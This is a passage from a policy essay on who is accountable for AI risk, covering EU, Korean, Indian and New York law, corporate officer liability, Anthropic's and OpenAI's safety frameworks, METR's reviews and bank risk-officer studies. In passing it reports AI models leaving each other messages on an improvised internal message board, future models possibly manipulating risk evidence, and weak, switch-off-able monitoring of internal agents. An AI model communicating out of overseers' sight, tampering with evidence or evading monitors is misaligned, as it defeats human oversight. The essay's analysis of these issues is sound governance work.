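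AI Act representatives can still face penalties for neglecting their own duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes authorised representatives in its definition of "operator", and member states must set penalties for operators that breach the Act. A breach of Article 22 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized firms pay at most the lower of the two. A compliance firm with a turnover of €2 million would risk no more than €60,000. The penalties for breaching Article 54 are less clear, because the Act's specific fines for general-purpose models apply to providers.

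Lawmakers can make representatives liable first and leave them to obtain the access they need, as the Medical Device Regulation does. A firm that may have to pay for a defective heart monitor has good reason to study the design file before it agrees to represent the manufacturer. The firm must also always be able to call on someone with a relevant degree and at least a year's experience in device regulation or quality management, or with four years of such experience and no degree. Diagnostic AI software can be both a medical device and a high-risk AI system. Its overseas maker's representative then needs such an expert under the Medical Device Regulation but not under the AI Act.

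This approach has limits because a small firm could not pay for a catastrophe whatever its contract said, and a large penalty for events it cannot influence would mainly raise its fees. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this problem by requiring platforms to give their representatives the powers and resources to cooperate with the authorities. Those powers help a representative answer questions promptly, but they do not extend to fixing the platform.

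### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Overseas AI companies above certain thresholds for revenue or Korean users must appoint a domestic representative, who submits the results of their safety measures to the government and applies for official rulings on whether a system counts as "high-impact". The representative also helps with safety measures for such systems, including checking that the documentation is up to date and accurate. Checking accuracy requires some independent knowledge of the model, but the Act does not specify where that knowledge should come from. The fine for failing to appoint a representative is at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

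India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 require a social media company with more than five million registered users in the country to appoint a Chief Compliance Officer, who must be a senior employee living in India. An officer who fails to ensure that the company exercises due diligence can be personally liable in proceedings over content that users post. Companies may be tempted to fill such a post with someone dispensable. In 2021 Twitter told the Delhi High Court that it had hired a contract worker for the job through an outside agency. The judge objected, and the company soon appointed an employee.

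In January 2026, India's IT ministry wrote to X's Chief Compliance Officer in India after people had used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of women on the social network. The ministry demanded a report within 72 hours, including a technical review of how Grok processed requests and generated images, and an account of the oversight the officer had exercised. The letter got the company's attention, which is the purpose of the post. But by then outsiders had found the failure and the images were public, and an officer in India would have had to ask engineers elsewhere how the model worked.

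### Overseers at organisations that use AI

Article 26(2) of the AI Act comes closest to requiring an accountable person to have both skill and power. It requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the overseer can understand their limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override outputs, and stop the system if necessary. Together, the two articles cover three of the four steps in catching a failure, from noticing a sign of it to acting on it.

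The word "necessary" makes the requirement weak, because the Act sets no examination or minimum training and lets the deployer decide whether its own staff are competent. Deployers must keep a system's logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control, and a supplier that runs the system on its own servers may control most of them. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must publish guidelines, so the standard may become more definite.

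The same law postponed the duty itself. Articles 22 and 26 were due to take effect in August 2026 for systems used in areas such as employment, credit and policing, but will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The dates moved mainly because technical standards were late, which left companies with no agreed way to show that they complied. The wording of both articles is unchanged.

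Systems already in use may be exempt for longer. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system in early 2027 need not comply with Article 26(2) unless the system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities using older systems have until August 2030 to comply.

The 2026 law also weakened a more general duty. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. These organisations must now take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened small ones. Cooley considers that the substance of the obligation remains and that organisations will have less to prove. That seems right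 for an office worker who uses a chatbot, but the change also means that until December 2027 no provision of the AI Act guarantees that a recruiter who supervises a hiring system is competent to do so.

### New York's vanishing officer

New York required large AI developers to make senior staff responsible for compliance, then removed the requirement about three months later. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI legislation, reproduces the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. That version required a large developer to have a written safety protocol before deploying a frontier model, roughly one at the leading edge of size and cost. The protocol had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance".

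The Act set no qualifications for these people and did not entitle them to any particular information, but other provisions would have helped them more. A developer could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a cautious officer would have had a legal ground for refusing deployment. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, so an officer who doubted a result could have asked someone else to repeat the test.

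Accounts of the original Act differ on whether it required an outside audit. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the Act required a yearly audit by an independent third party and that the amendment dropped it, but the signed text requires only a yearly review by the developer. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places the audit in earlier drafts, which probably explains the confusion. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, identifies the text it repeals as A. 6453-B, the version that AGORA reproduces.

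Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. The framework must also explain how the company's internal governance ensures that it carries out the rest of the framework, according to the California text at Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A company might describe a powerful responsibility officer or a committee.

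New York also requires a disclosure statement with designated contacts for government inquiries, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A contact has to answer these inquiries but need not have any power over a model. The state has dropped its ban on unreasonably risky deployments and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

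The requirement for named officers could return through regulation. The amended Act gives the New York Department of Financial Services, which will supervise frontier developers, broad power to make rules. The department's cybersecurity rules already require banks and insurers to have a qualified chief information security officer, who must sign a yearly statement on compliance with the company's most senior executive. The department could try to impose a similar requirement for AI, though a developer might argue that the legislature deliberately removed the post.

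Disclosure laws still depend on someone inside the company understanding what has happened. Under New York's amended Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. The second test stops a company from postponing the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. But if the people reading the logs do not understand them, probably nobody will file a report until an outsider complains. California's SB 53 allows 15 days in most cases. Unlike the New York law, it protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, so a warning may have a better chance of reaching someone in charge in California.

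### When American executives are personally liable

Civil penalties under the California and New York laws fall on the developer. An executive's risk of personal liability comes mostly from older law, starting with the duties officers owe their company. Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have addressed these duties in the most detail.

Delaware judges had long held that directors must oversee a company's compliance with the law. In January 2023, in a case about McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers owe a similar duty. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. Laster ruled that officers must make a good-faith effort to set up ways of getting information about their own areas. They must not consciously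 ignore warning signs, but must deal with them or report them to more senior people. An especially serious warning sign may require an officer to speak up even about someone else's area. The court dismissed the suit that March because the shareholders should first have asked the board to bring it.

The first part of this duty is useful for a responsibility officer, because someone in charge of catastrophic risk who never arranged to receive test results would be in a weak legal position. But liability requires bad faith, and an officer who reads an alert and honestly fails to see its importance has not consciously ignored it. This standard is more forgiving than Thompson's view that negligent ignorance is no excuse, and it requires less of officers the less they understand. An officer with a narrow job description also has a narrower duty. The duty is owed to the company, so people harmed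 by an AI system could not sue for a breach unless they were also shareholders.

Criminal law can be much harsher. John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a food retailer with about 36,000 employees. In 1971 federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He consulted his staff, who told him that the vice-president in charge of Baltimore was dealing with the problem, and he concluded that he could do nothing more useful himself. Inspectors found rodents again the next year. Park was convicted under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975.

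Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he intended the violation or took part in it. Lawyers call this standard the responsible corporate officer doctrine. An officer can argue that he or she was powerless to prevent the violation. Ignorance is a much weaker defence, as is reliance on trusted subordinates, especially after an earlier warning.

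The doctrine applies only where a statute creates a suitable offence, and neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act does. The food and drug law also covers medical devices, so the head of a company that sold defective diagnostic software could in principle be prosecuted as Park was. If legislators extended the doctrine to frontier AI, an officer with a real veto would not be excused because the engineers never explained the danger, but an officer who could not use their veto in practice would have a defence. Companies might respond by giving their safety officers less authority, unless the law also specified what authority they must have.

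## What AI companies' published rules show

The law largely lets employers decide what access and powers an officer has. Employers set out some of these in safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to go ahead. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), a commentary from the AI policy institute GovAI.

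The table compares the rules at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Anthropic entries come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The OpenAI entries come from its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Staff experts, who draft the Risk Report | Staff who run the tests, and the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation |
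| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership |
| Who can object | Colleagues who review the draft, staff who report breaches and, in one situation, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the board |
| Who checks | An outside firm, yearly, on procedure only; outside experts on substance in some cases | OpenAI itself, yearly; outside experts when the company wants them |
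| What the deciders receive | The full report, internal criticism and any outside comments | The group's recommendation, with a written justification for accepting the risk |

### Anthropic's officer and the people around the post

Anthropic's experts ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence in each draft Risk Report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an early example of a report reviewed this way, found a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would take harmful actions of their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review, METR wrote an outside one, and Anthropic published both. Under the current policy, the internal criticism goes to the board as well as the officer, but Anthropic does not promise to publish it.

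Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists in its contents a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may well find mistakes, but Anthropic warns in its policy that future AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. An officer would then need to know which parts of a report to distrust, and that takes more understanding than reading its conclusions.

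The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board, normally hear of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. But they must approve it themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose much the same danger. A company under commercial pressure would find that argument tempting, so it makes sense to require more people to agree to it. Williams and Freund would go further and require the board's approval for every model above a certain level of capability, which they think would increase accountability and take fairly little effort.

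The policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. The officer's duties include approving development and deployment decisions, which suggests a veto. But under the policy the two make the final decision together, and an officer who is also an employee may hesitate to oppose the chief executive.

The officer approves models, oversees and interprets the policy, and also helps to rewrite it. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months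 to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be right, but the people who proposed the longer interval were the same people who had missed the deadline.

A more important example concerns AI that can do AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold at which a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic revised the definition of the higher threshold in April and again in July.

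Williams and Freund report a defence of this kind of change. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even stop, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Rules with milder consequences may produce more honest assessments, but they also give an officer less to cite when refusing. Earlier versions described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and version 3.0 dropped that language. Anthropic says it is free to pause whenever it sees fit. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead or if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures, but concedes it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies.

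How much the officer has lost depends on how binding the old promise was. Williams and Freund were at first mainly critical of the change, because breaking a public promise would have damaged the company's reputation. They came to view the new policy more favourably, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy also had a footnote with an escape clause that applied if competitors did not take equivalent precautions. If an officer had cited the promise to try to stop a launch in 2025, the chief executive could have cited that footnote in response.

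Both known holders of the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, could understand the evidence, but the policy requires no technical qualification, so a later officer might not. The policy also does not require the officer to be independent. The ban on financial interests for outside reviewers does not cover the officer, and a co-founder could not hold the post if it did.

### How a warning can get around the officer

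The policy gives staff a way to report possible breaches, anonymously if they wish. They can report to the officer, among others, or choose an executive who does not answer to the officer. At least one board member receives any report about the officer's conduct. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, whether or not an investigation supported them. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly.

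This arrangement helps with the second of the four steps, getting a warning sign to someone accountable. It would also help in a case where staff had stopped raising objections with the officer because they expected to lose the argument. AIWI, which analyses whistleblowing at AI companies, points out that the channel covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports of other misconduct go through policies that Anthropic had not made public. But research partners and outside evaluators also seem to be allowed to use the channel, and since February 2026 employees have been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

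A channel for reporting breaches is less useful for something worrying that breaks no rule. An engineer who saw models leaving one another messages, as OpenAI's models did in May 2026, might not consider it noncompliance. They would more likely mention it to a manager or post it in an internal discussion, and both companies' published rules contain little about what should happen next.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the right people received a Risk Report on time even if its reasoning was poor. Outside review of the reasoning is compulsory only if at least one model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public report that readers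 could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review at any time. Anthropic has also invited other reviews, but Williams and Freund note that the company otherwise sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board committee

OpenAI relies on committees more than on a single officer. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, introduced in 2023, it assigned the Preparedness team to gather evidence, write regular reports and run safety drills. It also created the Safety Advisory Group, whose tasks included maintaining a fast-track process for emergencies. OpenAI (2025) described the group as evaluating risk levels, thresholds and safeguards. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees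 those decisions.

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. That September, the company said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with. Its chair at the time, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, so he is well qualified to understand a model evaluation. But as a part-time director, he depends on the company for information.

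The Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how OpenAI meets the EU's Code of Practice, names the companies responsible for compliance but not the individuals. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the Code. The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk among boards and executives, and the Irish company's directors oversee that risk for EU purposes. The document is a public summary of a longer framework, which may well name individuals. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

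Naming companies gives regulators someone to fine but leaves the problem of many hands largely unchanged. The framework includes a promise to show the Irish directors any material changes to the rules. It does not specify which test results they see, or whether they could stop a European launch that leaders in San Francisco had approved.

The framework is more specific about who can propose changes to it. They include the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Preparedness, the Head of Safety Systems, the Chief Information Security Officer, the compliance chief, the company's top lawyer and other executives. The legal department runs the process and decides which changes are necessary. OpenAI also assesses the framework at least once a year, considering factors the legal department finds relevant. Lawyers are a natural choice for a document about legal duties, but they are probably less likely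 than engineers to notice that a test no longer measures what it used to.

OpenAI must also record why a model's remaining risk is acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop being true. This record could help leaders without technical training. Suppose the justification depended on the model being unable to reach the internet during testing. A leader who knew this could see why an alert about internet access mattered without understanding network logs, provided that someone passed the alert on.

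The rules still require much judgement. OpenAI sorts models into tiers of risk, and some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new tier. A high score does not prove that it has, so the company also considers expert attempts to misuse the model, outside evaluations and the reliability of the tests. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because nobody could rule it out. This default reduces some of the risk from what leaders don't understand, but only if experts tell them how uncertain the results are.

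OpenAI's rules for incidents leave a similar gap. The company may learn of a problem from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. It then follows an incident plan for judging severity and notifying "appropriate internal teams". The public framework does not specify which incidents must be reported to an executive. A clearer rule might have helped before the break-in at Hugging Face.

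### Turnover in OpenAI's preparedness post

At least four people have led OpenAI's preparedness work since the company set up the team in October 2023. The first was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng took over. Weng left the company that November, and by July 2025 Quiñonero Candela had moved to run recruiting. OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025 and gave it to Dylan Scandinaro in early 2026.

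All four had strong technical backgrounds, so they could presumably understand what their teams found. But when the head changes often, each new one has to learn which tests are unreliable, which engineers tend to play down bad news and which objections the leadership has already rejected. Much of this is never written down. A department with a new leader every year may also find it harder to win an argument against a product team that wants to launch.

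The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, which the company denied. Both accounts could be partly true if most of the staff moved elsewhere and a smaller group remained, but no public evidence settles it.

There is a reasonable case for placing risk staff inside product teams. They see design choices while these are still easy to change, and they know where a model's logs are and who can explain them. A central team may get a nearly finished model shortly before launch, when any serious objection is hard to act on. It must also divide its attention among many projects.

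But a risk specialist inside a product team usually reports to a manager who wants the product to succeed, the kind of conflict that the EU's Code tries to prevent. Specialists spread across teams may also each see one odd event without realising that other teams have seen the same thing. Companies can avoid some of these problems by letting risk specialists work alongside engineers while reporting to an independent head, who decides their pay and promotion. A company that moves its specialists into product teams and abolishes the head's post would lose that protection.

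### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Other large developers describe their decision-making more briefly. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 assigns review of response plans to internal councils, including one for the safety of highly capable AI. Under the framework Meta published the same month, a leadership team considers the risk assessment and can approve a model, ask for more testing or require stronger safeguards. Amazon's framework also relies on review by senior leaders. These documents show that senior people decide, but contain little about which of them would have to answer for a mistake.

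Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or people they delegate to, receive a recommendation and assessments of a model's capabilities before and after safeguards, then make the final decision. The framework is also subject to Microsoft's ordinary internal audit and board oversight. As an old and heavily regulated company, Microsoft has the advantage of having had internal auditors before it had frontier models.

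xAI took another approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, which provides for "risk owners", each responsible for an area such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. That gives one person a clear reason to follow each danger closely. But the framework does not name the owners, and xAI is a fast-moving company where a risk owner may have other work to do.

Some of these companies have also let outsiders look at their internal practices. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers. An outside group can compare practices across companies, which no responsibility officer can do, but companies choose whether to take part.

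### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on accepted practices in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so companies could not meet all the criteria by copying their competitors.

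The governance criteria include whether each major risk has an owner, whether specific people can challenge management, and whether the company has a central risk function and an internal audit function. Both leading frameworks have changed since the study. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May. The table shows whether the newer documents meet these four criteria, but does not give numerical scores.

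| Governance item | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An owner for each major risk | One officer for the whole policy | Two legal entities, with no individual named |
| People who can challenge management | Internal reviewers, staff who report breaches, and the Trust | The Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee |
| A central risk function | Not described | Mentioned, but not described |
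| Internal audit | An internal review and a yearly outside check on procedure | A yearly self-assessment, with legal and compliance reviews |

Both companies score fairly well on challenge and poorly on audit. Anthropic's new Risk Reports would probably raise its score because they give the reasons for a decision to proceed. Dropping the commitment to pause would probably lower it, since Stelling and colleagues consider the lack of clear pause thresholds one of the most serious and widespread gaps.

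Anyone can check a score based on published documents, but this kind of scoring favors companies that write more down. A small developer whose chief scientist reads every test result could score badly, while a large one could raise its score by publishing a diagram of committees that seldom meet. Krawiec's argument about cosmetic compliance applies here, because a company that wants a better score can change its documents more easily than its practices. A low score is therefore better evidence that a safeguard is missing than a high score is that one works, though even a low score may only mean that the company's documents are brief.

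### The proposal for internal audit

Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that AI companies should adopt the Three Lines Model, a standard arrangement in corporate governance. The first line is the managers who run the work and own its risks. The second is specialists who help them manage those risks and question how they do it. The third is internal auditors, who check whether the first two lines are doing their jobs. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, so senior managers cannot simply ignore the auditors' findings.

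In this model an auditor would check both the experts who draft Anthropic's Risk Report and the officer who approves it. Schuett expects auditors to find risk practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He calls this an obvious first step and does not claim it would be sufficient. Ordinary corporate auditors would need help to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was sound, and a company that cannot keep a Head of Preparedness may struggle to recruit people who can both audit and judge such tests.

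The value of an audit also depends on what the auditor can open. Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), distinguish several levels of access:

- With black-box access, an auditor can send questions to a model and read its answers, much as a customer does.
- With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it to see what it can be made to do.
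- With what they call outside-the-box access, the auditor sees material about how the company built and tested the model, such as its code, documentation, training data and internal results.

An auditor who could only question OpenAI's models in June 2026 would probably not have learned about the message board the models had improvised on an internal server. Even white-box access might not have revealed it, because the evidence was in the logs of a test run. An internal auditor could in principle read those logs, and might also be cleared to read the most sensitive parts of a Risk Report. Outside auditors usually have to negotiate for every document, but the company can't dismiss or promote them as easily.

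### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews allow a rare comparison between a company's public account and the basis for it. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI systems automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. It also published an updated review alongside the original to account for changes that Anthropic planned to make to the report. The chief executive and the officer had already had the chance to approve the weaker, original report.

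The August report covered the risk that models would act against the company's wishes in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's defences against this include automated monitoring of the AI agents that its staff use. About half of the text that these agents handle passes through a monitor at some point. A second stage removes false alarms and sends about 50 transcripts a week to researchers, who read them. According to the public report, the monitoring misses some uses and there are simple ways to switch it off, but the details are only in the unredacted version. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August.

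In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and could not examine the underlying systems for their review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

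Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or on confidence that training had given the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

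This last finding shows the limits of what anyone can learn from published rules and reports. A careful outsider who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. Anthropic has a legitimate reason to hide the weak points, since future models might learn about them from the internet. The officer sees the full report and would not be misled in this way, but is still relying on a document, and Jurkovic and colleagues found that even the full report could not justify much confidence.

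METR had far better access for its next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether the missing material mattered. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. People with expertise similar to that of the company's own staff can evidently reach a different judgement on a question that the chief executive and the officer have to settle.

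Anthropic has promised to go further and give embedded outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the industry to do the job. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's public criticism in May and October suggests that these ties have not silenced it. His other objection, that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer.

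A company's practice can also differ from its written rules for long periods without anyone outside noticing. In its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers, automated filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, though it allows exemptions for trusted users. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters for biological weapons were off during 133 million exchanges between Anthropic's models and contractors, over about 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in August and downgraded a conclusion it had reached in February. Evidently, the officer could approve the February report without anyone having checked whether the filters were on everywhere.

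*Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists several other lapses that the August report disclosed, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these, and a company that discloses fewer may have looked less hard. Readers still cannot tell whether the officer discovered any of the problems, heard about them from staff or first read about them in the draft. The policy also does not require Anthropic to publish how often the officer has refused or delayed a model.

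## Statistical studies of risk and compliance officers

Outsiders cannot count how often Anthropic's officer has refused a model, but ordinary companies' share prices, bad loans, corrected accounts, fines and lawsuits are mostly public. Researchers have used these records to test whether firms with a powerful risk officer, a well-qualified finance chief or a heavily used whistleblowing hotline get into less trouble. Many of the studies concern banks because investigators identified failures of governance and risk management inside banks as among the main causes of the 2007–08 financial crisis, as Ellul (2015) notes in a review of the field.

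### Risk officers at banks

A bank's chief risk officer oversees its exposure to losses of every kind. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent this oversight was at US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was one of its five best-paid executives, if the officer's pay was close to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee met often. Pay is on the public record, and it roughly indicates whether a trader could safely ignore the risk officer.

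Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating results and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which is roughly how much a bank's shares lose on their worst days of the year. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets afterwards. In a 2010 draft covering 74 banks from 2000 to 2008, Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time and still found less risk when the index was higher.

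The index measures an officer's standing, not the ability to find a mistake in a model of mortgage defaults. If the results are right, a bank can reduce its risk by giving the officer more standing, even if the officer knows no more than before.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whom a bank's chief risk officer reports to, which is one part of the officer's standing. For a sample of up to 372 US banks, they measured return on equity and buy-and-hold return, which is what an investor would have earned by buying the shares at the start of the crisis period and keeping them. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better on both measures than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Aebi and colleagues also tested the usual signs of good governance,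 such as an independent board. Most had no significant relationship with performance in the crisis, and some had a negative one.

The result is plausible, because a risk officer who reports to the chief executive has to take bad news to the person whose plans it threatens. But the evidence comes from a single crisis, and shareholder returns are an imperfect measure of safety, since a bank can protect its shareholders while its borrowers or the taxpayer suffer. Kirschenmann (2011), who discussed the paper at a conference, also pointed out that risk management should have a special role in the governance of financial firms, which is a reason for some caution in applying the result outside finance.

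Few compliance officers have the arrangement that did best. In a 2025 survey by Compliance Week, a trade publication, compliance chiefs most commonly reported to the legal department or the company's top lawyer. At Anthropic, the officer decides jointly with the chief executive, and the board normally learns of the decision afterwards. The officer therefore has high rank but little independence from the chief executive, who is the person most likely to want a launch.

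### Careful firms appoint stronger officers

All these results could arise even if risk officers had no effect. Suppose that 50 careful firms each have a 5% chance of a serious failure and 50 careless firms each have a 20% chance, whoever their risk officer is. Careful firms are more likely to appoint a strong officer, so 40 of them do, compared with 10 of the careless firms. On average, 8% of the firms with strong officers will then have a serious failure, compared with 17% of the others. A researcher who compared only these two rates would wrongly conclude that a strong officer roughly halves the risk.

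Researchers can adjust for a firm's size or profits, but not for how careful it is, because the accounts don't show that. Ellul and Yerramilli deal with part of this problem. They measure the index before the crisis, which rules out the possibility that banks changed their risk officers in response to their losses. They also compare each bank with itself, which removes the effect of any permanent trait, such as a cautious tradition. Neither method helps if a bank's attitude to risk changes. A new chief executive who is worried about house prices might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest mortgages in the same month, and the officer would then get the credit for the sale.

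The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Liu, Xu and Liu (2021), in *To control or to compromise?*, found that American companies whose compliance chief held a more senior position were more likely to break the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. Senior compliance chiefs may be too close to management to stop bribery. But an oil company that works in corrupt countries needs a senior compliance chief more than a chain of bakeries does, and a company that has just been through a bribery scandal may promote its compliance chief to reassure prosecutors. A senior officer may also uncover bribes that a junior one would have missed, so more recorded violations could mean that the officer was doing the job well.

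A law that requires firms to make an appointment allows a better test of its effect, because firms must then make it whether or not they are already careful. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used the Act as a natural experiment, comparing changes in risk at banks that had to create these posts with changes at other banks over the same period. They found no evidence that either requirement reduced risk.

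This is probably the most important result in the literature on risk officers, and it can be read in at least two ways. One is that the banks' own carefulness explained most of the earlier findings. The other is that a risk officer's standing matters, and the Act could not secure that by requiring banks to fill the post. A bank that never wanted a risk officer can appoint a quiet one and carry on as before, which is consistent with Krawiec's work on cosmetic compliance. The test also has limited statistical power, because most of the banks that needed a risk committee under the Act already had one.

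Either reading suggests that rules requiring an AI developer only to fill a post may achieve little. The EU's Code of Practice calls for more, but it leaves so much to the company's discretion that a reluctant developer could probably treat its risk monitor the way a reluctant bank treats its risk officer.

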